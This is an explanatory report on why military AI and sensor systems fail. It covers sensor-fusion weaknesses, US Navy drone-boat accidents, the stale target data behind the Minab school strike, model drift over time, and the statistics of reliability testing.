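Many systems use sensor fusion, which combines the data of several sensors into one picture of the surroundings. The basic idea is to give each sensor a weight that matches its usual precision. If a camera and a lidar estimate the distance to a truck as x₁ and x₂, with typical errors of σ₁ and σ₂, the best combined estimate (for independent errors without bias) is

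x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Suppose the truck is 100 metres away, the camera is usually right to within 10 metres and the lidar to within 1 metre. The lidar then gets 99 per cent of the weight, and the combined estimate is slightly better than the lidar's alone. If the lidar stops working and the software detects the failure, the camera still gives 100 metres, give or take 10. But if stray pulses make the lidar report 60 metres, the combined estimate is 60.4 metres with a stated error of about 1 metre, which is worse than using the camera alone.

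Neural networks learn a more complicated rule than this formula but have the same weakness. Zhao, Zheng and Li explain in *SARFusion* (2026) that most fused detectors always combine their sensors in the same way, so bad data from one sensor contaminate the good data from the other.

Fusion also does not guarantee that a detector will work with only one sensor. Thai and colleagues collected results for detectors that use both cameras and lidar, scored by mean average precision, which is averaged over several types of object.

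| Detector | Both working | Camera views lost | Lidar lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoME | 71.2 | 63.2 | 42.4 |
| SparseFusion | 71.0 | 59.7 | 0.0 |
| CMT | 70.3 | 61.7 | 38.3 |
| TransFusion | 66.9 | 61.6 | 0.0 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 |

SparseFusion performs almost as well as MoME when both sensors work, and only a test without lidar reveals the difference. TransFusion scores zero in that test because it uses lidar points to select which parts of the camera image to process, so it can't use the image without them.

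The fused detector MoME was designed to keep working when it loses a sensor, and it does. But when Thai and colleagues simulated crosstalk, in which a lidar picks up the pulses of other lidars, MoME's score fell to 10.8, compared with 42.4 with no lidar at all. This is the clearest measured case of false data doing more harm than missing data, but it isn't typical. In published results for other fused detectors, crosstalk lowered scores by only a point or two. MoME's designers had trained it for sensors that fail outright, so it probably did not treat a lidar that was still sending points as broken.

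### Two accidents with drone boats

In real accidents it is much harder to find out which part failed. Reuters reported in August 2025 on two accidents in US Navy tests of autonomous boats. In July, a boat stalled off California, and while officials were trying to fix a software problem, a second boat hit it and jumped over its deck. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the first boat as adrift and the second as approaching at high speed. Some weeks earlier, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water.

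The OECD incident database entry *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), which was written automatically, attributes the accidents to "AI system failures". The evidence is less specific and comes mainly from one unnamed person with direct knowledge. The Navy and the two boat builders declined to comment.

| Possible cause | What Reuters reported |
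|---|---|
| Trained model | Nothing |
| Other software | Software failures in both accidents |
| Communications | Breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software |
| Hardware | Nothing |
| People | Human error in both accidents, without details |

The collision may have happened because a vision model did not recognise the stationary boat, because a navigation program never received that boat's position, or because a person didn't stop the second boat in time. Each of these failures needs a different repair, and retraining the model would help only with the first. The Pentagon has since paused a contract worth almost 20 million dollars with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. The pause is consistent with a software problem, but the Pentagon has not explained the accidents.

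To tell these causes apart, investigators need reliably timestamped recordings of each sensor's data, the model's outputs, and the commands sent by the software and the crew. Without these recordings, people tend to blame the most talked-about component.

### Remedies and what they cost

The best remedy for a dirty lens is to clean it. *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) notes that software can only partly make up for a physically obstructed sensor. The physical alternatives it lists include compressed air, coatings, sprays and lenses that vibrate to shake off water. On a small drone, any of the powered devices would add weight and leave less battery power for other uses.

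Simple software checks can look for frames that are black, blurred or identical to the last one, for gaps in the time stamps, and for jumps in position that the vehicle could not have made. Subtler faults need a trained detector, and *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) identifies a shortage of example images as the common obstacle for research on dirty lenses. Developers also cannot assume that an accurate model will detect bad input, since Corso and colleagues found that accuracy was largely independent of the ability to flag unfamiliar inputs. At ten frames a second, a check that wrongly rejects 1 per cent of good frames raises a false alarm about every ten seconds, and a crew will soon switch the check off.

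Redundancy adds expense, weight and power consumption, and it protects only against faults that the sensors do not share. If each of two cameras fails on one flight in 100, independently of the other, both fail on one flight in 10,000. But if fog blinds both on one flight in 200, it causes nearly all the double failures, and a third camera would not help, though a radar or thermal camera might. Redundancy can also hide faults from the people who should repair them, because fusion may cover up a degraded sensor without identifying it, as Possenti and colleagues observe.

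Zhao and colleagues propose a more flexible kind of fusion. Their detector has three parallel branches, one for camera, one for lidar and one for both together, and it selects a branch for each object. It can use the camera for a distant pedestrian and the lidar for a nearby car in the same frame. However, a model trained on simulated faults makes the selection, and it may select badly when other kinds of fault occur.

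Training on simulated faults helps when the simulation covers the fault. Essl and colleagues trained a version of BEVFusion on a mix of complete, camera-only and lidar-only data. Its mean average precision stayed at about 67 with both sensors working. With only the lidar it rose from 56 to 64, and with only the cameras from 1 to 20, which is still too low to be much use. *MambaFusion* (2026) presents a detector also trained with missing sensors, which averages 68.5 under a range of corruptions, against 74.9 on clean data. Such training may not carry over to other faults. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier experiments in which training on one type of blur did not prepare a network for others, and training on several types slightly reduced its performance.

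Retraining a whole detector takes a lot of computation, so some researchers add a small repair module to a finished one and train only that. Thai and colleagues' module raised the car detector's score from 34.6 to 54.7 in snow and from 42.0 to 62.2 in rain, while the time per frame grew from 43.5 to 47 milliseconds. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar add-on gained 4.4 points in low light, but only about one point when cameras dropped out. Repair modules can clean up damaged data but can't replace data that never arrived. When Thai and colleagues' module was added to MoME, it didn't help with a missing lidar and lowered the score on clean data by half a point.

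All of these remedies need testing, and waiting for faults to occur naturally would take too long, so testers cause them on purpose, a method called fault injection. For cameras, *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) provides driving images with simulated scratches, rain and dirt. Possenti and colleagues have published 94 routines that damage camera, lidar or radar data at four levels of severity. The routines also record which frames they changed, so testers can check whether a system's diagnosis was right. Testing for timing and computing faults requires the real onboard computer, connected to a simulator. Yuan and Kurdahi put the cost of that equipment at under 5,000 dollars, compared with more than 50,000 for a test car.

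Time is the larger constraint on testing. Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that each run takes 12 minutes, so 1,000 runs take 200 hours. Preparing 20 types of fault by hand adds 240 hours, which they cut to just over three by having a language model write the test scenarios. The runs still take as long, and many more are needed to test faults that occur together, as they do in the field. The 94 routines form 4,371 pairs, and running each pair once would take more than five weeks of continuous testing, in one scenario and at one level of severity. Testers therefore have to start with the combinations that are likely in their own conditions, such as a cold battery and a fogged lens.

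## What happens when the data behind a system are old or wrong?

Most military systems depend on stored data as well as live sensors. A reconnaissance drone carries a map and a file of vehicle types, and a targeting system draws on databases that list the purpose and coordinates of buildings. If an entry in such a database is wrong, the result will be wrong even if every component works as designed. Somebody has to correct the entry, because retraining the model won't change it.

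Some entries are stale, meaning they were true when written but the world has since changed. Suppose 1 per cent of the sites on a list change their use each year and nobody rechecks them. The share of entries still right after t years is 0.99^t, so after seven years about 68 entries in a list of 1,000 are wrong.

Other entries had the wrong label from the start. A model learns mistakes from wrong labels in its training data, and wrong labels in the test data distort its score. If 50 of 1,000 test images have wrong labels, a perfect model scores 95 per cent. Consistent mistakes are harder to find. If the labellers took every self-propelled gun for a tank in both the training and test images, the model will learn to do the same and the test will count its answers as correct.

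Duplicate entries also cause errors, because an analyst may correct one entry for a building and overlook another. If two databases copied a claim from the same old report, an officer who compares them will see two sources that agree, although there is only one. Sometimes the right information exists, but in a database that is not connected to the one people are using.

### The strike on the school in Minab

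On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The school shares a block with a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and its building was once part of the base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence had separated the school from the base since sometime between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building were gone, and the school had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. It also had a website with photographs of its pupils and appeared in a local business listing, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties.

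Counts of the dead differ, partly because the explosions left many bodies unrecognisable. The highest count comes from Iranian state media, as cited in Cohen's July 2026 CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

| Source | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, in Cohen | 182 | 168 |
| Iranian officials in March, in The New York Times | at least 175 | most |
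| Minab's prosecutor in April, in Airwars | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, October | 157–168 | 123–125 |

The figure of 168 children is probably a mistake, since other outlets gave 168 as the total number of dead, and the prosecutor later lowered that total to 156. Airwars has the names of all 157 people in its minimum count.

The missiles were almost certainly American. Weapons experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile, and the United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, told Congress that the incident correlated with a US strike. He also described the site as an active IRGC base. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), the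 Pentagon had not published its inquiry by 23 October, and a UN mission had counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

What went wrong inside the US military is much less certain, because almost everything known about it comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### How the wrong entry survived

People briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency had given Central Command data in which a code marked the building as a military target. Officers at Central Command used this outdated information to create the coordinates for the strike. When the agency's data are old, officers are supposed to check them against newer material from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery. In March, investigators did not yet know why nobody had caught the error.

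An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an account of a Los Angeles Times report, explains that the analyst recorded them in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering changes by hand. Its automated successor, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had warned in 2020 of long-standing deficiencies. The problem extended beyond Iran, as some of the target data for Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old.

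The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. Age alone can't explain the error. Images that old would date from about 2019, but a satellite image from 2018 already showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation. So either the images were older than reported, or they showed a school and nobody looked closely enough.

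US doctrine also provides for target vetting, an optional step in which analysts check the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command requested it. There was little time for it, since US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Checking each target for one hour would have taken 100 analysts ten hours.

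The most damaging claim comes from Cohen's sources, who say that the databases contained warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency". If that is right, the military knew about the general problem and accepted the risk.

Fewer people were available to catch individual mistakes, too. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. According to Erfan, the Pentagon had also cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. TribLIVE reports that a Central Command spokesman denied the figure of one but gave no other. A former Pentagon official quoted in the same article said that the no-strike list, which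 names protected places, was well known to be out of date and that work on updating it had stopped.

### The part that AI played

Officials at first thought AI was an unlikely cause, and told The New York Times in March that the strike probably resulted from ordinary human error. A week later, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported much the same, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. The base was a deliberate target, meaning one that planners select in advance, and probably came from a list compiled over decades. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the strike, because a simple internet search could have found the school.

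In 1999, with no AI involved, the CIA relied on outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the air strike killed three people.

AI has a larger role in Bloomberg's September 2026 account of the unreleased Pentagon review. In Erfan's summary, investigators listed overreliance on AI alongside outdated intelligence and staff cuts, so the newsletter's headline, which mentions only AI, overstates the finding. Maven had cut the time needed to work on target lists from hours to minutes, and some Central Command staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it didn't. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in them, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. According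 to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the site as a target.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. The wrong label came from a database that people maintained by hand, and none of the reports describes a trained model examining the school and misclassifying it as a base. If Maven did recommend the site, it may just have taken the label from the database, as heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* suggests. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials say that AI systems in the war largely worked as programmed but that people may have been unable to keep up.

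AI therefore seems to have contributed mainly because it was fast and because staff trusted the software to perform a check that it did not perform. Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that more than 179 data feeds now flow into Maven, and that language models raised the number of targets it can process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000. At that rate, old entries can reach commanders much faster than analysts can recheck them.

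CNN's sources describe warnings about old data, but Bloomberg's describe staff who waited for a warning that never came. The warnings may have appeared in one program but not another, or commanders may have seen them while junior staff did not. The unpublished inquiry may explain this contradiction.

### What would have caught the error

The simplest safeguard is an age limit. Each entry records when somebody last checked the site, and if that date is too old, the software blocks the entry until somebody checks again. The Pentagon apparently had a weaker version. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), its target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and officials ignored them. A block that only a named officer could lift would have been harder to ignore, though it would also have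 delayed strikes on many genuine targets on the first day of the war. It could still have failed at Minab, because staff had already reviewed the building several times without changing its label, and a careless review would have reset the date without correcting the entry.

A source record, or data provenance, shows which image or report each piece of information came from, how old that evidence is, and who has changed the entry since. It also shows when two entries that seem to confirm each other have the same origin. At Minab, it would probably have shown that the military label was based on evidence from before the fence went up, but it could not have shown that the building was now a school. Someone would still have had to notice the date, question the label and look at a new image.

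Data validation consists of automatic checks on data before anyone uses them. Basic checks look for missing coordinates or impossible dates. The Minab entry might well have passed them, because a building can have correct coordinates and the wrong label. A cross-check against independent sources would have had a much better chance of catching the error. The Decoder mentions comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and sending anomalies to a person. The school had a website and a business listing that such a check could have found. Albergotti describes computer vision software that compares satellite images of a site for changes, though it is unclear whether anyone requested this for Minab.

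Cross-checks miss places that have left no public trace, such as a clinic that opened last week, and an enemy could put a false school on a map to protect a barracks. A mismatch should therefore lead to human review rather than automatic deletion. The second source also has to be current. If nobody had added the school to the no-strike list, comparing the target with that list would have given false reassurance.

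Sharing corrections between databases would have addressed the failure most directly. If all the databases used the same identification number for a building, a note in one could suspend the entry in the others until an analyst resolved the discrepancy. The 2019 note would then have reached the target database years before the strike. This would not have helped if the analyst had missed the changes, and it requires enough staff to resolve disputed entries.

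Corrections also need to spread after an accident, since other entries may have the same fault. Cohen's sources say Central Command shared what investigators had learned from interviews with only a handful of officers, although this information could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. By early July the Pentagon had not ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official told Cohen that the independent inquiry replaced that review and that the two could not run at the same time.

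A label audit estimates how many of a database's labels are wrong. Auditors draw a random sample, examine each site or image without seeing the existing label, and count the disagreements. If they find 40 wrong labels in a sample of 500, about 8 per cent of all the labels are probably wrong. An audit of the Iranian target list could have shown commanders roughly how much of it was wrong, but it would probably not have found the school. A sample of 500 from a list of 10,000 has a 5 per cent chance of including any particular building. Auditors could improve those odds by concentrating on old entries in towns. The same method works for training images, provided that the auditors know more than the original labellers or at least don't share their mistakes, such as labelling self-propelled guns as tanks.

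The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reported in September that Central Command had since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Palantir has added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for errors that people missed and for reasons to rule the target out.

Wrong targets are rare, so most warnings from such a checker would probably be false, but it could still be useful. Suppose it caught 9 of the 10 wrong targets in a list of 1,000 and raised 50 false alarms. At an hour per target, analysts could review the 59 flagged targets in 59 hours, while reviewing the whole list would take 1,000. The checker would still miss one wrong target, and analysts might be less likely to question it because the software had passed it.

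The checker also needs good records from outside the target database, or it will only repeat what the database contains. Such records may be getting scarcer. According to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), an unreleased Pentagon report says that the department's centre for protecting civilians cut most of its staff and scrapped a records database while it was developing an AI assistant.

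## How do models lose accuracy over time?

A model with fixed weights goes out of date in much the same way as a target-list entry that stays the same after the building changes. Engineers call distribution shift "drift" when it develops after a unit starts using the model.

### Four patterns of drift

Suppose the model on the reconnaissance drone labels 90 per cent of vehicles correctly on the day the unit receives it. How its accuracy varies over the next two years depends on what else changes.

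A sudden change makes accuracy drop all at once. If the unit switches to a cheaper camera in March, accuracy might fall to 70 per cent on the first flight and stay there. This pattern is the easiest to explain afterwards, because the records show when accuracy fell and staff can check what changed at that time.

A model loses accuracy gradually when its targets change gradually. Suppose it correctly identifies 90 per cent of the enemy's old trucks but only 50 per cent of a new type, and the enemy replaces 2 per cent of its fleet with the new type each month. After t months, accuracy is 90 − 0.8t per cent, or about 80 per cent after a year. Accuracy falls by only about 0.2 points a week, which is too small a change for an operator to notice.

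When conditions change in a recurring cycle, accuracy rises and falls with them. It falls when the snow comes, recovers in spring and falls again the next winter. A cycle can be as short as a day. A thermal camera shows differences in temperature, and a truck that is warmer than the ground in the afternoon may be cooler than the ground before dawn. In between, the two are the same temperature and the truck is almost invisible in the image. *Caltech Aerial RGB-Thermal Dataset in the Wild* (2024) reports that such reversals noticeably harmed models that label the parts of a thermal image.

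When an enemy keeps changing its tactics, a model's accuracy repeatedly falls and recovers. For example, it falls when the enemy starts to hang nets over its trucks, recovers after the developers retrain the model on pictures of nets, and falls again with the next countermeasure. Unlike the weather, an enemy can respond to the model's failures, and one who discovers what the model misses will do more of it.

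Real accuracy curves mix these patterns, and a few tests aren't enough to separate them. A model that scores 90 per cent in July and 80 per cent in January could be declining steadily or varying with the seasons, and finding out which requires another test the following July.

A change of season can improve a detector's accuracy at one site and reduce it at another. *Beyond Clear Skies* (Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch, 2026) tested systems that detect drones with ground-based cameras. In computer-generated scenes that differed only in the weather, the detectors' miss rate rose by 15.8 percentage points in snow and 12.7 in fog, while false alarms hardly changed. In real recordings from two fixed cameras, one detector's average precision rose from 74 in summer to 83 in winter at the first site, perhaps because bare trees hide drones less well than leafy ones. At the second site it fell from 91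 to 75 because the detector's boxes fitted the drones less closely. The detector still missed fewer drones there in winter than in summer, so a unit that only needs to know whether a drone is present could ignore the drop.

### Measurements on civilian data

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, set out to measure how common such decay is. They took 32 data sets from hospitals, airlines, finance and weather forecasting, and four standard types of model, from linear regression to a small neural network. The models predicted numbers, such as the next day's temperature or the delay of a flight. For each of the 128 combinations, the researchers simulated 20,000 deployments. Each time, they picked a random date, trained the model on the year before it, and tested the model on data from a random later time. Their measure was

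relative error = mean squared error at the later time ÷ mean squared error at deployment

so a value of 2 means that the error has doubled. Models got worse with age in 91 per cent of the combinations, a figure that counts how many declined and not how far. Some declined slowly. Others stayed accurate for a year before their errors shot up, while another type of model remained accurate on the same data. Errors also rose and fell with a yearly rhythm in hospital and airport data that had no visible seasons. In the weather data, a network trained on only three months had higher peaks of error than one trained on a full year.

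A model with fixed weights always gives the same answer to the same input, so its expected error can change only if the mix of inputs and correct answers changes. Vela and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that changes in the data cannot fully explain ageing. They deliberately chose data without abrupt changes, but the data must have shifted in ways that their charts did not show. Their results still matter in practice, because they show that a model can lose accuracy while its inputs look stable.

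Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test on images, text and medical records in *Wild-Time*. They trained models on data from earlier years, then compared their accuracy on held-out data from those years with their accuracy on data from later years. Four of the six tasks illustrate the range of results.

| Task | Training period | Later period | Accuracy, training period | Accuracy, later period |
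|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land use in satellite images | 2002–2015 | 2016–2017 | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Sex of pupils in school portraits | 1930–1969 | from 1970 | 98.0% | 79.5% |
| Topic of news headlines | to 2015 | after 2015 | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Return of patients to hospital | 2008–2013 | from 2014 | 73.0% | 61.3% |

Yao and colleagues put the average drop at 20 per cent, although the scores in their main table fall by only about 12 points on average. They included only data sets in which accuracy fell substantially, so neither number is a typical rate of decay. They tried 13 training methods, many of them meant to cope with changes in the data, and none was consistently better than ordinary training.

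The models that are most accurate at first can also lose the most accuracy over time. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained models on all the school portraits up to a given year, tested them on every other period, and repeated this for many cut-off years. The best convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small local patterns, scored about 93 per cent on portraits from the period they were trained on and lost almost 14 points on later ones. A simpler network lost only 7 points, but it started at 69 per cent, so it scored 62 per cent on later portraits, compared with 79 per cent for the best convolutional networks. Developers should therefore compare models by their likely accuracy at the time of the next update, rather than by their first score or their steadiness alone. On another task, sorting scientific papers by subject, most models lost only about 3 points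 on a 100-point scale, whatever their design.

### Steady averages and growing errors

Hospitals learn which patients died and which recovered, so researchers can track a model's accuracy for years. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reviews several such studies. Models that predicted deaths in Maryland hospitals stayed effective for more than a year before gradually declining. Seven models of kidney injury kept their ability to rank patients by risk over nine years, but their calibration got worse.

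*Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance*, published in 2026, measured this kind of failure by applying a 2016 model that predicts severe tooth loss, unchanged, to survey data up to 2024. The probability that the model gave a person with the condition a higher risk than a person without it fell only slightly, from 0.864 to 0.850. But the ratio of actual to predicted cases fell from 1.01 to 0.79, so by 2024 the model predicted about 127 cases for every 100 that occurred. If the drone's confidence scores drifted to the same degree, labels given 80 per cent confidence would be right only about 63 per cent of the time. An operator who reports everything above 80 per cent would pass on many more errors, even though the model still ranked likely tanks above unlikely ones.

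A model's average accuracy can also stay the same while its accuracy in some conditions falls. Suppose the drone's model is 90 per cent accurate on each of ten flights in September. In November, it is 98 per cent accurate on eight flights over open fields, where the crops are gone, and 58 per cent accurate on two flights over villages, where crews have started to hide trucks under roofs. The average is still 90 per cent, but the model is now close to useless over villages. Vela and colleagues found this pattern in some of their models, where the median error stayed low while the gap between the best and worst quarters of the results widened. The median is especially misleading because it does not change however bad the worst results become.

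Changes within a model's data can also offset each other. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a 2026 study of Polish intensive care from 2010 to 2020, found that 15 of 37 risk factors had a significantly different link with death in the later years, after adjustment for the other factors. The prediction model ranked patients about as well as before because the changes partly cancelled out, but its risk estimates had shifted. Such changes may not keep cancelling out, and may not do so for every kind of patient. For the drone, the remedy is to report accuracy by terrain, season and vehicle type, including the worst results, although each group then needs enough labelled pictures.

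### Why age is a poor guide

A model does not necessarily lose accuracy steadily as its training data ages. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, Zhao, Shu and colleagues (2026) used records from 15 Hong Kong hospitals to train the same type of model separately on each year from 2008 to 2017, then tested every version on patients from 2018. The 2008 version was the worst at predicting deaths, with a ranking score of 0.852, where guessing would give 0.5. The 2013 version was the best, at 0.881, slightly ahead of the 2017 version at 0.878. That difference may be chance, but being four years older did the 2013 version no visible harm. Predictions of length of stay improved more steadily with newer data, but only by a tenth of a day over the whole decade.

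Recurring conditions also weaken the link between a model's age and its accuracy. When snow returns, a drone model trained last winter may be more accurate than one trained in August. In Yao and colleagues' test, models were more accurate on school portraits from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s, even though the older portraits were closer in date to the training data. Including the date as an input does not necessarily prevent seasonal changes in accuracy. *Emerging algorithmic bias*, a 2025 study that followed three models of surgical risk for ten years, found that the pneumonia model's accuracy continued to vary with the seasons even though its developers had made the month of surgery available as an input. All three models also became less accurate and less well calibrated over the decade.

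How much accuracy a model loses depends on how much conditions have changed and whether the model relies on the things that changed. A rule to retest every 12 months is easy to administer and better than no rule, but a unit that changed its cameras in the first month would wait 11 months for a retest.

### The opponent as a cause of drift

Models can lose accuracy quickly in computer security, where, unlike in most of these studies, there is an opponent. Malicious software often generates new internet addresses automatically, so that defenders cannot block them all. *DRIFT* (2026) tested models that recognise such addresses, and found that those trained on data from 2023 started with low error rates but degraded rapidly within one or two years. Fraud detection is a less clear case. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), a score that combines precision and recall fell by 24 to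 30 per cent over four successive periods. It fell most steeply when fraud dropped from 3.49 to 3.13 per cent of cases, and rarer fraud lowers precision even if the fraudsters do nothing new.

An enemy can cause every kind of distribution shift. New vehicles and camouflage change the pictures the model receives. A good decoy produces the same picture as a real tank, but the correct label is now "decoy", so training on more pictures of tanks alone will not help. New tactics change how often each situation occurs. Trench Art's *Ukraine Penetrates The Fog Of War* describes how, in October 2025, Russian vehicles began advancing in fog, which hid them from drones overhead, and broke through Ukrainian lines around Pokrovsk in early November. The tactic worked for a few weeks, until the Ukrainians adapted. A test set with the usual share of foggy days would have underestimated the problem, because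 the Russians chose foggy days to advance.

The war in Ukraine is also the best public evidence of how quickly an opponent can adapt. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study from the French institute Ifri, divides the development of aerial drones into eight phases in four years, or about six months each. It reports that drones steered through a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot block, overturned the contest between drones and jamming in 2024, and that machine learning became the focus the next year. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, written by Molloy for the Australian Army Research Centre, draws on interviews with 38 soldiers, engineers, officials and other experts, and describes innovation cycles measured in weeks. One interviewee said that the circuit boards, software and radio frequencies of small attack drones had changed within a year. The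 drone analyst Samuel Bendett, cited by the think tank CEPA, put the cycle of new drones and new defences at between two weeks and three months, while the war correspondent David Kirichenko told CEPA that a few months was typical. An opinion article in Defense Daily recommends a faster pace, saying that updates must reach the front within 48 to 72 hours.

These estimates differ partly because they count different things. A phase of the war may include many new designs, and a new design may include many small software updates. None of the estimates is a rate of accuracy loss. A new radio frequency wouldn't affect the drone's image model, because it doesn't change what a truck looks like. A switch from analogue to digital video, which Molloy also reports, changes the pictures that reach a model on the ground. Improvised armour, another adaptation in Kostiuk and colleagues' study, changes a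 vehicle's outline and could affect the model whether it runs on the drone or on the ground.

A simple calculation shows why the pace still matters. Suppose each countermeasure lowers accuracy by L points from its normal level A, the enemy introduces one every c weeks, and the developers need r weeks to repair the model completely. As long as r is shorter than c,

average accuracy = A − L × r ÷ c

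If a model is normally 90 per cent accurate, loses 30 points to each new countermeasure and takes three weeks to repair, its accuracy averages 82.5 per cent when the enemy introduces a countermeasure every 12 weeks. The average falls to 67.5 per cent when the enemy introduces one every four weeks. If the enemy introduces one every two weeks, the next countermeasure arrives before the last repair is finished, and the model never gets back to 90 per cent.

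### Whether civilian decay rates carry over

Very little public data tracks a fielded military model's accuracy over time. Project Maven's scores from Afghanistan, the Philippines and Ukraine come closest, but they are separate snapshots of different places and different versions of the software. As *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out, a single snapshot of data cannot show drift, however researchers split it into training and test sets.

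Civilian rates of accuracy loss are a poor guide to military systems. They vary widely. Models used in intensive care lost about 0.03 in ranking score over a decade, while models that detect malicious addresses decayed rapidly within two years. The rates also depend on which data researchers chose. Yao and colleagues kept only data in which accuracy fell, while Vela and colleagues left out abrupt changes, which are to be expected in war. Accuracy fell by only 4 points on satellite images of land use, which seem the closest match to military reconnaissance, but nobody was disguising the sites in those images, as an enemy might.

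A military model is most likely to lose accuracy at the rate seen in civilian models when it is used for peacetime surveillance of things that change slowly, for example to identify warships in port. Even then, that rate could stop applying on the first day of a war, when the navy being watched leaves harbour, paints over its markings or puts out decoys.

The methods of these studies apply to military systems better than their numbers do. An armed force that has kept its old models and its dated, labelled images could test each model on images from every later month, as Holzinger and Colletti did with school portraits, and plot how accuracy declines on its own equipment. All the test images would have to be newer than the training data, and someone would have to pay for the labelling. The curve would show how quickly a past enemy adapted, but a future enemy might adapt faster.

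## How much testing does it take to show that a system is reliable?

A drone system that completes ten test flights without a failure may be reliable or merely lucky. Each further success makes luck a less plausible explanation, and a short calculation gives the number of flights needed to support a particular claim of reliability.

### The zero-failure rule

Let R be the probability that the system succeeds in one trial, such as one flight. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances in another, the probability of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. A drone that breaks down on one flight in ten has a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of completing ten flights in a row, so ten successful flights are weak evidence that a drone is more reliable than that.

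To claim a reliability of at least R with confidence C, testers need a run so long that a system with a reliability of only R would complete it with a probability of at most 1 − C:

Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(R), which is negative and therefore reverses the inequality, gives the zero-failure rule:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

For 95 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence, n must be at least −2.996 ÷ −0.0513, or 58.4, so testers need 59 trials. The confidence level means that a system less than 95 per cent reliable would pass the test less than 5 per cent of the time. It is not the probability that this particular system is at least 95 per cent reliable, which also depends on what testers knew beforehand.

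If testers allow one failure, they have to add the probability of exactly one failure, n(1 − R)Rⁿ⁻¹, to the left side of the first inequality, so they need more trials.

| Reliability to show (95% confidence) | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

To show that at least 95 per cent of two-hour drone flights finish without a breakdown, a unit would have to fly for 118 hours. Showing that at least 99.9 per cent do would take 5,990 hours, or about 250 days of non-stop flying.

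The rule protects the buyer against a bad system, but good systems will often fail the test too. A system that is 99 per cent reliable has only a 55 per cent chance of completing 59 trials without a failure. With 93 trials and one failure allowed, its chance of passing rises to 76 per cent. Testers have to choose between these plans before they start, because extending a test whenever it goes badly gives a poor system extra chances to pass.

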